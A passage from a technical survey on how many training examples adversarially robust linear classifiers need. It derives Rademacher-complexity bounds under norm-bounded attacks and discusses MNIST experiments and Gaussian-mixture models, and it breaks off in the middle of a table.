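For a nonincreasing loss φ, the worst loss over the perturbation set is φ applied to the attacked score, so the inequality also applies to F̃. Suppose that d = 784, W = 1, p = 2, γ = 0.1, and every input has ℓ2 norm at most 1. The standard generalization bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, with probability 95%, from about 58,000 examples without an attack and 72,000 under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01. The bound is therefore sufficient, but its benchmark is weaker than in the VC case because it compares the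 learner with the lowest robust ramp loss in the class, which can be well above the lowest robust risk.

### Proof of the two bounds

Define u = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ, which is a vector, and v = (1/n) Σ σᵢ, which is a number. Substituting the attacked scores into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

(A) Rad(F̃) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖_r* ],

where the supremum runs over all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. Multiplying a fair random sign by a fixed label leaves it a fair random sign, so the natural complexity is Rad(F) = E sup ⟨w, u⟩.

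For the upper bound, we take the supremum of each of the two terms separately, which can only increase the total. The first term gives Rad(F). In the second, the best w depends on the sign of v. If v is positive, the best choice is w = 0, with value 0. If v is negative, the best choice is the w with the largest ℓr* norm in the class, and the value is ε|v| times this norm. Since v is as likely to be negative as positive, the second term comes to

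T = ½ · ε · (largest ‖w‖_r* in the class) · E|v|.

The largest ℓr* norm is WD. When p ≤ r*, the ℓr* norm of a vector is never larger than its ℓp norm, and the two are equal for a vector with a single nonzero entry, so D = 1. When p > r*, by Hölder's inequality, spreading the weight evenly over all coordinates maximizes the ℓr* norm, so D = d^(1/r* − 1/p). This is the same exponent as before, because 1/r* = 1 − 1/r. The mean of |v| is at most the square root of the mean of v², which is 1/√n. Hence T ≤ εWD/(2√n).

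The lower bound uses two symmetries. Reversing all the random signs turns u into −u and v into −v without changing their joint distribution. Therefore

(B) Rad(F̃) = E sup [ −⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖_r* ].

The class also contains −w whenever it contains w, and both have the same norm, so we can replace w by −w in (B):

(C) Rad(F̃) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖_r* ].

A sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, so we can average (A) and (C) inside a single supremum, where the terms with v cancel. This gives Rad(F̃) ≥ E sup ⟨w, u⟩ = Rad(F). Averaging (B) and (C) in the same way cancels the terms with u and gives Rad(F̃) ≥ E sup εv‖w‖_r* = T. Khintchine's inequality, which bounds the average size of a random sum from below, gives E|v| ≥ 1/√(2n), and the theorem follows.

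The attacked complexity is therefore at least max(Rad(F), T) and at most Rad(F) + T, and these two bounds differ by at most a factor of two. For large n, T is close to 0.4 εWD/√n.

### The first results

Yin and colleagues proved the first tight result of this kind, for ℓ∞ attacks. The attack term in their bounds is εW·d^(1 − 1/p)/√n, which agrees with the general theorem at r = ∞ up to constants. Their 2018 proof contains a small error. They derive a supposedly exact formula for the supremum in (A) by giving each weight wⱼ the same sign as uⱼ, but then maximize over w without enforcing this choice. This gives the wrong signs when εv is larger than some |uⱼ|. For example, with one feature, u = 1 and εv = 3, the formula gives a supremum of 2W, but w − 3|w| is never positive, so the true supremum is 0. The formula is therefore only an upper bound, but the theorem still holds with the constant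 in its lower bound halved.

At about the same time, Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, proved an upper bound for general ℓr attacks, without a matching lower bound. They limit two norms of the weights at once, ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and ‖w‖_r* ≤ M, and assume that every input has ℓ2 norm at most R. Then

Rad(F̃) ≤ M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n).

(Their classifiers also have an offset b, but the bound contains no term for it, so it needs b = 0 or an offset that counts as one of the weights.)

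The two papers drew nearly opposite conclusions from almost the same formula. Khim and Loh wrote that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, whereas Yin and colleagues found an "unavoidable dimension dependence" unless the weights have bounded ℓ1 norm. The conclusions differ because Khim and Loh treat M as a constant. If we limit only ‖w‖₂, M can be as large as √d·M₂ for an ℓ∞ attack, and the bound then depends on the dimension d.

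### Choosing a norm for the weights

The dimension factor for the most common norms is as follows.

| Limit on the weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 (p = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ (p = ∞) | 1 | √d | d |

For MNIST images, √d is 28 and d is 784. The factor is 1 exactly when p ≤ r*, and Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing p from this range. For an ℓ∞ attack, r* = 1, so the only choice is p = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, p can be anything from 1 to 2, and for an ℓ1 attack, every p is in the range.

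In practice, people usually keep the weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖_p to the training loss, a method called regularization, rather than by imposing a hard limit W. Robust optimization leads to a similar penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) showed this in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* for the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a norm penalty and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score). If an adversary has a total budget c to divide among all the training inputs, and no linear classifier separates the training set, then minimizing the worst-case sum of hinge losses is the same as minimizing the ordinary sum plus c‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm.

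Moving one input by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖∗, so the whole budget c raises the sum of the losses by at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary achieves this bound by using the entire budget on one example whose hinge loss is already positive. Such an example exists for every w because the data are not separable.

In adversarial training, each input has its own budget ε, and the equivalence is no longer exact. For example, three training examples might have scores 0.5, 1.2 and 3, with ε‖w‖∗ = 0.4.

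| Training objective | Sum of losses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 0.5 |
| Robust hinge loss, budget ε for each example | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.1 |
| Hinge loss plus ε‖w‖∗ for each example with positive robust loss | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Hinge loss plus ε‖w‖∗ for every example | 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 |

The last row is also the worst case for an adversary with a shared budget of 3ε. The attack adds no loss on the third example, because its score remains high enough after the attack, but the full penalty counts that example anyway. Khim and Loh point out that this makes the full penalty overly conservative when a good robust classifier exists. They propose either minimizing the robust hinge loss directly or using the objective in the third row. The fraction of examples with positive robust loss depends on w in a complicated way, so to use the third-row objective they replace this fraction with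 each of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 in turn, solve an ordinary regularized problem for each, and keep the best solution.

All of these objectives penalize the dual norm of the attack, which corresponds to p = r*, the largest exponent that the rule allows. A smaller exponent has a drawback that the dimension factor D does not reflect. D compares classes with the same W, but the same W allows fewer weight vectors when p is smaller. For example, a vector of ℓ2 norm 1 that spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28, so an ℓ1 class needs W = 28 to include it. The next table assumes features between −1 and 1 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1. It uses the standard bounds on natural complexity, W√(d/n) for p = 2 and W√(2 log(2d)/n) for p = 1.

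| Class | Natural complexity, times √n | Attack term, times √n |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm at most 1 | 28 | 1.4 |
| ℓ1 norm at most 28 | 107 | 1.4 |
| ℓ1 norm at most 2 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

The second class contains the first. It has the same attack term but a natural bound almost four times as large, so if the best classifier needs all the pixels, switching to the ℓ1 norm only does harm. The third class contains every vector of ℓ2 norm 1 with at most four nonzero weights. If one of these is good enough, the ℓ1 norm greatly reduces both terms. Yin and colleagues also suggest ℓ1 constraints for neural networks and report supporting experiments on digits. In the linear case, this approach relies on a classifier with few large weights being good enough.

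### How the scale of the data changes the ratio

The predicted ratio of robust to natural sample size depends on the data through the natural complexity. Awasthi and colleagues improved the standard estimate of this complexity for exponents between 1 and 2. For example, suppose p = 4/3, n = d = 10,000, and the i-th training input is the i-th unit vector. The exact natural complexity is then 0.001W, compared with 0.0173W under the older bound and 0.0013W under the new one. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 raises the complexity to between 3.5 and 6 times its natural value, but using the older bound as the natural complexity would suggest an increase of less than a third.

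For p = 2 the natural complexity is easier to estimate. If every input has ℓ2 norm R, it lies between WR/√(2n) and WR/√n, and it is close to the upper end when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The attack term for an ℓ∞ attack is at most εW√d/(2√n), so for nearly orthogonal inputs the ratio is at most about

1 + ε√d / (2R).

Whether the upper bound on the ratio grows with the dimension d depends on how R changes with d. If every feature is +1 or −1, then R = √d, so the dimension cancels and the ratio is at most 1 + ε/2 (or 1 + ε with the constants of Yin and colleagues). If we rescale the inputs so that R = 1 in every dimension, the upper bound becomes 1 + ε√d/2, which grows without limit as d increases.

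For random data we can calculate the ratio itself. Let each feature be +s or −s with equal probability, independently of everything else. For p = 2, the supremum in (A) is W times the ℓ2 norm of the vector with entries max(|uⱼ| − εv, 0). When n and d are large, the uⱼ and v behave like normal variables, and the ratio approaches

E_h √( E_g [ max(|g| − (ε/s)h, 0)² ] ),

where g and h are independent standard normal variables. The dimension appears nowhere in this formula. Only the attack radius relative to the size of a feature matters. With ε = 0.1, the values are as follows.

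| Dimension d | Ratio with features ±1 | Ratio with ‖x‖₂ = 1 | Upper bound with ‖x‖₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.002 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 784 | 1.002 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.002 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.002 | 40 | 51 |

The attack barely changes the complexity in any dimension when the features are ±1, but when inputs have length 1, it raises the predicted number of examples needed at d = 10,000 by a factor of 4.4², or about 20.

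For data of this kind, however, the dimension dependence becomes noticeable only when robust learning is already impossible. With ‖x‖₂ = 1 and d = 10,000, each feature has size 0.01, so an adversary who can change it by 0.1 can set it to zero or reverse its sign. Once ε reaches the feature size s, the adversary can turn every input into the zero vector, and no classifier in the class is robustly correct on any input. This already happens at d = 100, where the ratio is only 1.13.

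Sparse inputs are a fairer test. Suppose d is a million and each input has 100 features equal to +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, roughly as when a text is represented by the words it contains. Each input then has length R = 10, and with ε = 0.1 the ratio lies between 3.5 and about 6. The adversary cannot erase the nonzero features, so the task may be quite easy. For example, if one feature is always present and equals the label, the classifier that puts a weight of 1 on it has an attacked score of 0.9 on every input. Here the theorem does predict that a solvable problem needs at least 12 times as many examples under attack.

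### Does the attack term enlarge the generalization gap?

The prediction assumes that a larger complexity of the scores means a larger generalization gap. The lower bound doesn't establish this, because the contraction inequality gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the scores. For example, if ε exceeds the ℓr norm of every input, all attacked scores are zero or negative, so the robust ramp loss is 1 for every classifier on every example. The class of losses then contains a single constant function and has Rademacher complexity 0, while the complexity of the attacked scores keeps growing in proportion to ε.

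The form of the attack term explains the mismatch. For a given w, the attack lowers the score of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖_r*. It therefore shifts the average score on the training set and on new data equally. If the loss is a straight line over the whole range of scores, the robust gap is exactly equal to the natural gap. Rademacher complexity still rises, because a class of constants of different sizes can correlate with random signs whenever the signs do not add up to zero. (The usual proof that complexity is a lower bound on the largest gap subtracts a correction for the average values of the functions, and this correction is large enough to absorb the attack term.)

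The ramp loss is not a straight line, so the shift can affect its gap. However, we can remove the dimension factor from the bound by setting aside the classifiers that are useless under attack. Let p = 2 and suppose that every input has ℓ2 norm at most R. No score can exceed WR before the attack. If ε‖w‖_r* is at least WR, every attacked score of w is therefore zero or negative, and its robust ramp loss is 1 on every training example and every new one. Its generalization gap is exactly zero, however the sample turns out. We only need uniform convergence for the remaining classifiers, which satisfy ε‖w‖_r* < WR. Repeating the upper half of the proof for them gives an attack term of at most WR/(2√n), and therefore an attacked complexity of at most

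WR/√n + WR/(2√n) = 1.5 WR/√n.

The standard bound for natural learning is WR/√n. For the same γ, robust uniform convergence thus needs at most about 1.5² = 2.25 times as many examples as this bound gives, whatever the dimension, attack radius and attack norm. In the sparse example, the attack term falls from 50W/√n to 5W/√n. This is compatible with both lower bounds, which show that dimension dependence is unavoidable for the complexity of the scores over the whole class, including classifiers that no robust learner would consider. The gap in the ramp loss can avoid this dependence.

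The attack can still force a smaller γ, which means learning needs many more examples. Suppose some w gives every example a score of at least 1, and the attack lowers each score by 0.8. Without an attack, this classifier has zero ramp loss at γ = 1. Under attack, the scores may be as low as 0.2, so γ has to shrink to 0.2 to keep the loss at zero. The bound on the gap contains the factor 1/γ, so the complexity term becomes five times as large, and keeping it at its old level takes 25 times as many examples, even before we count the factor of 2.25. This increase depends on how much of its original score the best robust classifier keeps under attack, and not directly on d.

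## Linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits

For ℓ∞ attacks, the bounds for limited weights imply that the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy should shrink when the weights have a small ℓ1 norm, and otherwise should grow with the number of pixels. Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST with linear classifiers. They trained on only 1,000 images at a time to make the gap easier to see, and ran each setting ten times, with a fresh random sample each time.

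### An exact attack on ten classes

A linear classifier for ten digits has a weight vector w_k for each digit k and predicts the digit with the highest score ⟨w_k, x⟩. An attack succeeds if it lifts any wrong digit above the right one, y. Against a single rival k, this is a two-class problem with weight vector w_y − w_k, so the formula for the worst perturbation applies. The adversary picks the best rival, which leaves the attacked margin

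min over k ≠ y of [ ⟨w_y − w_k, x⟩ − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ ].

The classifier is robustly right on the image exactly when this number is positive.

Yin and colleagues trained the classifiers by minimizing the average cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes) on attacked images, plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. They alternated between attacking a small batch of images with the formula and adjusting the weights. The formula finds the worst perturbation for the margin, which is not always the worst for the cross-entropy. For example, brightening a pixel may raise the strongest wrong digit's score relative to the correct digit's, while darkening it would do the same for the other eight wrong digits, and the loss depends on all nine. The attack is therefore exact when used to measure errors but only approximate when used for training.

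### The two experiments

The first experiment varied the attack radius and the penalty λ. A larger penalty gave a smaller gap. The plot in Yin and colleagues' 2019 slides covers radii up to 0.03 and penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and its vertical axis shows gaps from 5 to 35 percentage points.

In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues set λ to zero and changed the number of pixels from the usual 784. They made 196-pixel images by replacing each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squared values. They made 3,136-pixel images by replacing each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2. They considered the comparison fair because both operations preserve the ℓ2 norm of every image. The gap grew with the number of pixels. The radius went up to 0.015, and the plot's vertical axis runs from 10 to 35 points.

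For the larger images, the result is an effect of brightness rather than dimension. If a classifier puts weight v on an original pixel of value a, we can put v/2 on each of its four copies in the larger image, which have value a/2. The copies contribute 4 · (v/2) · (a/2) = va to the score, the same as the original pixel, but their absolute weights add up to 2|v|, so the adversary can change the score by twice as much. No other way of dividing the weight gives the same contribution with a smaller total absolute weight. An attack of radius ε on the larger images is therefore equivalent to an attack of radius 2ε on the originals. Gradient descent also passes through equivalent classifiers in both cases if it starts from zero weights and uses the same batches and step sizes.

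The comparison between 784 and 3,136 pixels thus shows only that the gap grows with the attack radius. If the four copies of each pixel had kept the full brightness a, a weight of v/4 on each would have given the same score and the same damage as on the original image, so quadrupling the dimension would have made no difference. Results for the smaller images are harder to interpret because their pixels can be up to twice as bright, which weakens the attack, but the images also lose detail.

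### The multi-class bound

Yin and colleagues also proved a margin bound for K classes. Suppose that every w_k has ℓ2 norm at most W, and fix a margin γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of every such classifier is at most the sum of three terms:

- the fraction of training images with an attacked margin of at most γ,
- (2KW/γ) · [ ε√(Kd/n) + (1/n) Σ_k E‖Σ_{i: yᵢ = k} σᵢxᵢ‖₂ ],
- 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

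For a limit on another norm ℓp, d^(1 − 1/p) replaces √d, and the dual norm of ℓp replaces the ℓ2 norm in the sum. With p = 1, the dimension disappears from the attack term, as in the binary case. (The factor 2 in the second term should probably be 4. The proof bounds the complexity of the losses by the whole second term, and the general bound contains twice that complexity. The calculation below uses the printed factor, which favours the bound.)

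The bound depends on the norm of the images. MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so the mean squared norm of an image is 784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²) ≈ 87.8, and the root-mean-square norm is R ≈ 9.4. For K = 10 and n = 1,000, with 100 images of each digit, the images contribute about 18.7 W/γ to the second term. An attack with ε = 0.015 adds 0.8 W/γ at 784 pixels. The third term is 0.13 for δ = 0.05.

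Whether the bound is vacuous (above 1) depends on W/γ. The last two terms add up to less than 1 only if γ is at least 21.5W. The margin of an image x is at most 2W‖x‖₂, which is about 19W for an image of typical norm. When γ is at least 21.5W, such an image counts as an error in the first term, however well the classifier does on it.

Some images have larger norms, but not enough of them to rescue the bound. Since the mean squared norm is 87.8, at most a fraction 351(W/γ)² of the images can reach a margin of γ. The bound is therefore at least

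1 − 351(W/γ)² + 18.7(W/γ) + 0.13.

This is above 1 for every W/γ up to 0.059, and beyond that point the second term alone is above 1. So with 1,000 images the bound is vacuous for every linear classifier and every choice of γ. (The figure of 18.7 is an upper estimate, and the true value is probably slightly lower. With the factor of 4 from the proof, the conclusion holds with plenty of room.)

The second term shrinks slowly as the number of images grows. If a classifier achieves attacked margins of 3.7W, a fifth of the maximum for a typical image, the term is about 5 for 1,000 images. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.5 million images, roughly 40 times the size of the MNIST training set.

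We also cannot compare robust and natural learning by dividing this bound by its natural counterpart, because the two bounds differ even when ε = 0 and the problems are identical. In that case, the robust theorem has a complexity term of 18.7 W/γ, while the natural theorem in the same paper has one of about 11.9 W/γ. The difference arises because the robust proof bounds the contribution of each digit separately, which introduces a factor that grows with √K.

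### Predicting how the gap changes

A bound that is far too large can still be roughly proportional to the true gap, and then the ratio of its values with and without an attack would be informative. In the robust theorem, the attack part divided by the image part is about ε√d/R, and the binary bound of Yin and colleagues gives the same expression. The predicted ratio of adversarial to natural complexity is therefore at most about 1 + ε√d/R.

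| Pixels | Bound on the ratio at ε = 0.1 | Bound on the ratio at ε = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 784 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 3,136 | 1.60 | 1.09 |

The sharper constants of Awasthi and colleagues, which apply to two classes, would halve the excess over 1 in every entry.

The predicted ratio and the measured gap both increase with the number of pixels, so the direction of the prediction is right. The formula also depends on ε and d only through ε√d, so it correctly gives the same result for doubling the radius as for quadrupling the number of pixels in this way.

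The formula underestimates the size of the increase, however. The experiment stopped at ε = 0.015, where the formula allows an increase of at most 9% over natural learning. The individual values in the plot are hard to read, but its axis runs from 10 to 35 points, which suggests that the largest gap was at least about twice the smallest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the gap, but it means the formula predicts the increase poorly.

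A likely reason is that the formula compares the attack with the norm of the image, whereas errors depend on the image's distance from the decision boundary. Take a weight vector of ℓ2 norm 1 that spreads its weight evenly over 3,136 pixels. An attack with ε = 0.015 lowers an image's score by 0.015 × 56 = 0.84. This is 9% of the typical image norm, but 84% of the margin of an image at distance 1 from the boundary. The theory can account for this through a smaller γ, but predicting the gap that way would require the trained classifiers' margins under attack, and the experiment reports only accuracies.

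The ratio also assumes the same limit W with and without an attack and at every resolution. With λ = 0, the experiment imposed no such limit. If some classifier robustly separates the training images, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so their size depends on when training stops. The dimension test therefore does not strictly test the theorem.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, later found the opposite order. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images at the same three dimensions, again with ten runs per setting, and the gap was larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136. Chu concludes that dimension is not in itself a penalty, which fits the argument about brightness. But the experiment is weak evidence about linear classifiers, both because it uses networks and because it cannot have used the same combination of images and attack as Yin and colleagues. Chu's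 attack takes a single gradient step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, while the small images of Yin and colleagues can have pixels as bright as 2.

### A smaller gap or a better classifier?

The ℓ1 experiment has a different weakness, which is that Yin and colleagues plot only the gap between robust training and test accuracy. As *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out, the gap measures only the difference between two risks. If a penalty lowers robust training accuracy from 90% to 75% and leaves robust test accuracy at 65%, the gap falls from 25 points to 10, but the classifier is no better on new images. A large enough λ sets all the weights to zero, which closes the gap completely and makes the classifier useless. We therefore can't tell from the plot how much of the reduction came from lower training accuracy rather than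 higher test accuracy. Yin and colleagues also didn't try an ℓ2 penalty for comparison. Their theory favours the ℓ1 norm in particular, but almost any penalty that shrinks the weights might have reduced the gap.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, avoid both problems, although they use synthetic data, labelled by a fixed linear classifier (the teacher). Before each robust experiment, they find the largest ℓ∞ radius at which some linear classifier still classifies every training example correctly under attack, and they attack only with smaller radii. Robust training accuracy can therefore reach 100%, and when it does, the gap equals the robust test error.

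This comparison is between two training methods instead of two penalties. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, while ordinary gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The bound for each method comes from the same Rademacher complexities as before, with the norm of the teacher in place of W. The table leaves out constants and a common factor of 1/√n, and "sparse" means that only k of the d entries are nonzero.

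| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | ℓ1 better, by over 20 points with few examples |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 better, by more than without an attack |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ1 not always better |

The last row is a counterexample to the simple rule that classifiers facing an ℓ∞ attack should have small ℓ1 norms. In that row, both bounds have the same attack term, but the ℓ1 bound is larger because its other term is d√(log d) instead of √(kd).

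In the first row, the bounds fail to predict the result. They are slightly better for the ℓ2 method without an attack, and their attack term is the same for both methods. In the experiment, the two methods did about equally well on clean data, but the ℓ1 method did much better under attack. Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds were too pessimistic about the ℓ1 method. Its advantage disappears as the radius approaches the largest value that the training set allows, because both methods then find the same classifier.

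## Two Gaussian classes

Nobody knows how many MNIST images the best possible learner would need, so experiments on images cannot tell us how far a bound is from the truth. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a distribution simple enough to analyse completely. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, and g consists of d independent standard normal variables. (In this section σ without an index is the noise level, not a random sign.) The inputs form two round clouds centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has ℓ2 norm √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and σ = c·d^(1/4) for a constant c. The noise in each coordinate therefore outgrows the signal as d increases. The adversary uses an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε.

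### Why one example is enough without an attack

For a fixed weight vector w, the score y⟨w, x⟩ of a new input is normally distributed with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The robust risk of w is therefore

Q( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Setting ε = 0 gives the natural risk.

Suppose the learner sees a single example and uses w = yx, which has the same distribution as θ + σg. The inner product ⟨w, θ⟩ is close to d, because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels and contributes only about σ√d. The length ‖w‖₂ is about √d · √(1 + σ²), or σ√d when σ is well above 1. The natural risk is then about Q(√d/σ²) = Q(1/c²), whatever the dimension. It is 1% for c = 0.65 and 0.003% for c = 1/2. (Schmidt and colleagues prove the 1% guarantee only for c up to about 0.09.)

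This classifier is accurate even though w and θ point in very different directions. With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the angle between them is about 79 degrees. The two classes are so far apart that even a small component of w along θ separates them.

### Why the averaged classifier needs more under attack

With n examples, the learner can average the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The result has the same distribution as θ + (σ/√n)g. The errors in its coordinates still cancel in ⟨w, θ⟩, but they add up in ‖w‖₁, where only absolute values count. When the noise dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8 · dσ/√n. The attack multiplies this by ε, and the classifier survives only if the product is smaller than the signal d. That requires

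n > (2/π) · ε²σ² ≈ 0.64 c² · ε²√d.

The corresponding theorem of Schmidt and colleagues assumes σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, one example is then enough for a robust risk of at most 1% if ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4, and 64ε²√d examples are enough for larger ε up to 1/4.

With these constants, σ = d^(1/4)/32 and ε = 1/4, and coordinates of θ equal to ±1, the formula for the robust risk shows that a single example is enough for robust learning until d reaches about 600 million. The gap between natural and robust learning grows like √d, but with so little noise it appears only when d is very large. The numerical examples below use c = 1/2, for which the gap appears at much smaller d.

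### The lower bound for every learner

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner, linear or not, can do much better than averaging. In the proof, they draw θ with independent standard normal coordinates and ask what the learner can know about it after n examples.

Given the sample, θ is again normally distributed, with mean m equal to n/(σ² + n) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ. To the learner, a new input with label y is therefore normal with mean ym. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract ym from the input. Positive and negative inputs then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and every classifier is wrong half the time.

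It remains to see when m is this small. Averaged over θ and the sample, each coordinate of m is normal with variance n/(σ² + n). The largest of d standard normal variables stays below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The adversary thus succeeds with at least this probability whenever

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d),

and the expected robust risk is then at least (1 − 1/d)/2. With σ² = c²√d, this is the ε²√d/log d in the theorem. The attack in the proof is weak: it shifts all inputs of a class by the same vector, and it does not depend on which classifier the learner chose.

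A factor of log d remains between this bound and the averaged classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, closed the gap for random θ by computing the smallest achievable risk for every n. The best learner moves each coordinate of m towards zero by ε, sets coordinates smaller than ε in absolute value to zero, and uses the results as weights. It therefore ignores every coordinate that the adversary could erase. The following table gives the approximate number of examples needed for a risk of 1%, with c = 1/2 and ε = 1/4.

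| Dimension d | Natural learning | Robust, averaged classifier | Robust, best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 100 million | 1 | 117 | 37 |

In high dimension, the number of samples the best learner needs grows like ε²√d/log d. The lower bound therefore has the right order, and averaging uses more samples than necessary by a factor of order log d. The largest coordinates of m are about √(log d) times the typical size, so they remain useful under attack at a sample size where typical coordinates do not, and there are enough of them to classify with.

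The cost isn't specific to ℓ∞ attacks. Against an ℓ2 attack of radius √d/4, the averaged classifier needs about σ²/15 examples, which is again of order √d, although one example still suffices without an attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that for two equally likely Gaussian classes of this kind, the classifier with the lowest natural risk also has the lowest robust risk under ℓ2 attacks. So the learner is looking for the same classifier in both tasks, and under attack has to find it more accurately. (This changes if one class is more common than the other, because the two optimal boundaries then differ.)

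*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap to a more general family of Gaussian models. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a similar effect in simplified transformers that receive labelled examples as part of their input and don't adjust any weights to the new task. After adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks, such a transformer approaches the lowest possible robust risk on a new task from clean examples alone. Under mild conditions, it still needs more of these examples than natural prediction does for the same excess risk.

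### Rates for large samples

The results so far concern a fixed target such as 1%. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, instead fixed the distribution and studied how fast the excess robust risk falls as n grows. They measure the difficulty of a problem by the signal that an attack leaves over. Let z be the vector in the attack ball closest to θ. For round clouds, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is

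r = 2‖θ − z‖₂ / σ,

and the lowest possible robust risk is Q(r/2). For an ℓ∞ attack, θ − z is θ with every coordinate moved towards zero by ε.

Their main result is that the excess robust risk of the best learner, in the worst case over all problems with the same r, is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

up to lower-order terms in r. It holds for any convex, symmetric attack set and for clouds of unknown elliptical shape. The learner that achieves this rate estimates the mean and covariance of the data, computes z from the estimates, and uses the optimal formula as if they were exact.

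The averaged classifier does not achieve it, because in general it converges to the wrong limit. In one of the simulations by Dan and colleagues, d = 50, σ = 1, ε = 0.1, and θ has first coordinate 1.1 and all others 0.1. An adversary can erase the signal in every coordinate except the first, so the best robust classifier uses only that one and has a robust risk of 15.9%. The average converges to θ, which has a robust risk of 19.9%, so collecting more examples does not bring its risk down to 15.9%. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the difference hardly matters, because the noise is so low that both limits usually have a negligible risk.

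The lower bound comes from a comparison with natural learning. An adversary can move the two centres from ±θ to ±(θ − z), so the excess robust risk is at least the excess natural risk for the shifted Gaussians. Natural and robust problems with the same signal r have essentially the same rate. The attack increases the number of examples needed because it weakens the signal.

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the strength of the original signal. For σ = 1 and an ℓ2 attack of radius ε < ‖θ‖₂, the exponential factor in the rate increases by a factor of e^(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖θ‖₂ = 4, this is about 2.6 for ε = 0.25 and 33 for ε = 1, so the larger attack requires roughly 33 times as many examples as no attack for the same small excess risk. Dan and colleagues point out that the increase can range from a constant to exponential in d.

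These ratios are misleading for the 1% target in the table. With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and coordinates of θ equal to ±1, the exponential factor is about 10^(−87) without an attack and 10^(−49) with one. The factors differ by a ratio of about 10^38, but both are effectively zero in practice. The rates also describe the limit of large n for a fixed distribution, and the estimator needs more than d examples before it can invert the sample covariance. They don't describe what happens near √d examples, the range where learning to 1% succeeds or fails.

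### What uniform convergence predicts

We can compare the true value with the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The bound depends on the length of the inputs and on the margin.

An input has squared length of about d + σ²d, so its length is R ≈ √d · √(1 + σ²). This is close to c·d^(3/4) once σ is well above 1. The natural complexity is at most R/√n, and it is close to this bound because the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. The attack adds at most ε√d/(2√n), which is about ε/(2σ) of the natural complexity, and this fraction shrinks as the dimension grows.

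For the margin, take the classifier w = θ/√d. Its scores have mean √d and standard deviation σ, which is much smaller, so we can choose γ close to √d. If the coordinates of θ are ±1, the attack lowers every score by ε√d, and γ has to shrink to about (1 − ε)√d. The complexity term in the bound is 2/γ times the complexity. To make it at most α we need about

4c²√d / α² examples without an attack, and 4c²√d / ((1 − ε)²α²) with one.

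Both numbers are of order √d. The next table uses c = 1/2, ε = 1/4 and α = 0.1, with γ set four standard deviations below the mean attacked score. The target α is ten times weaker than the 1% in the previous table.

| Dimension d | Bound, natural | Bound, robust | Increase in complexity, at most |
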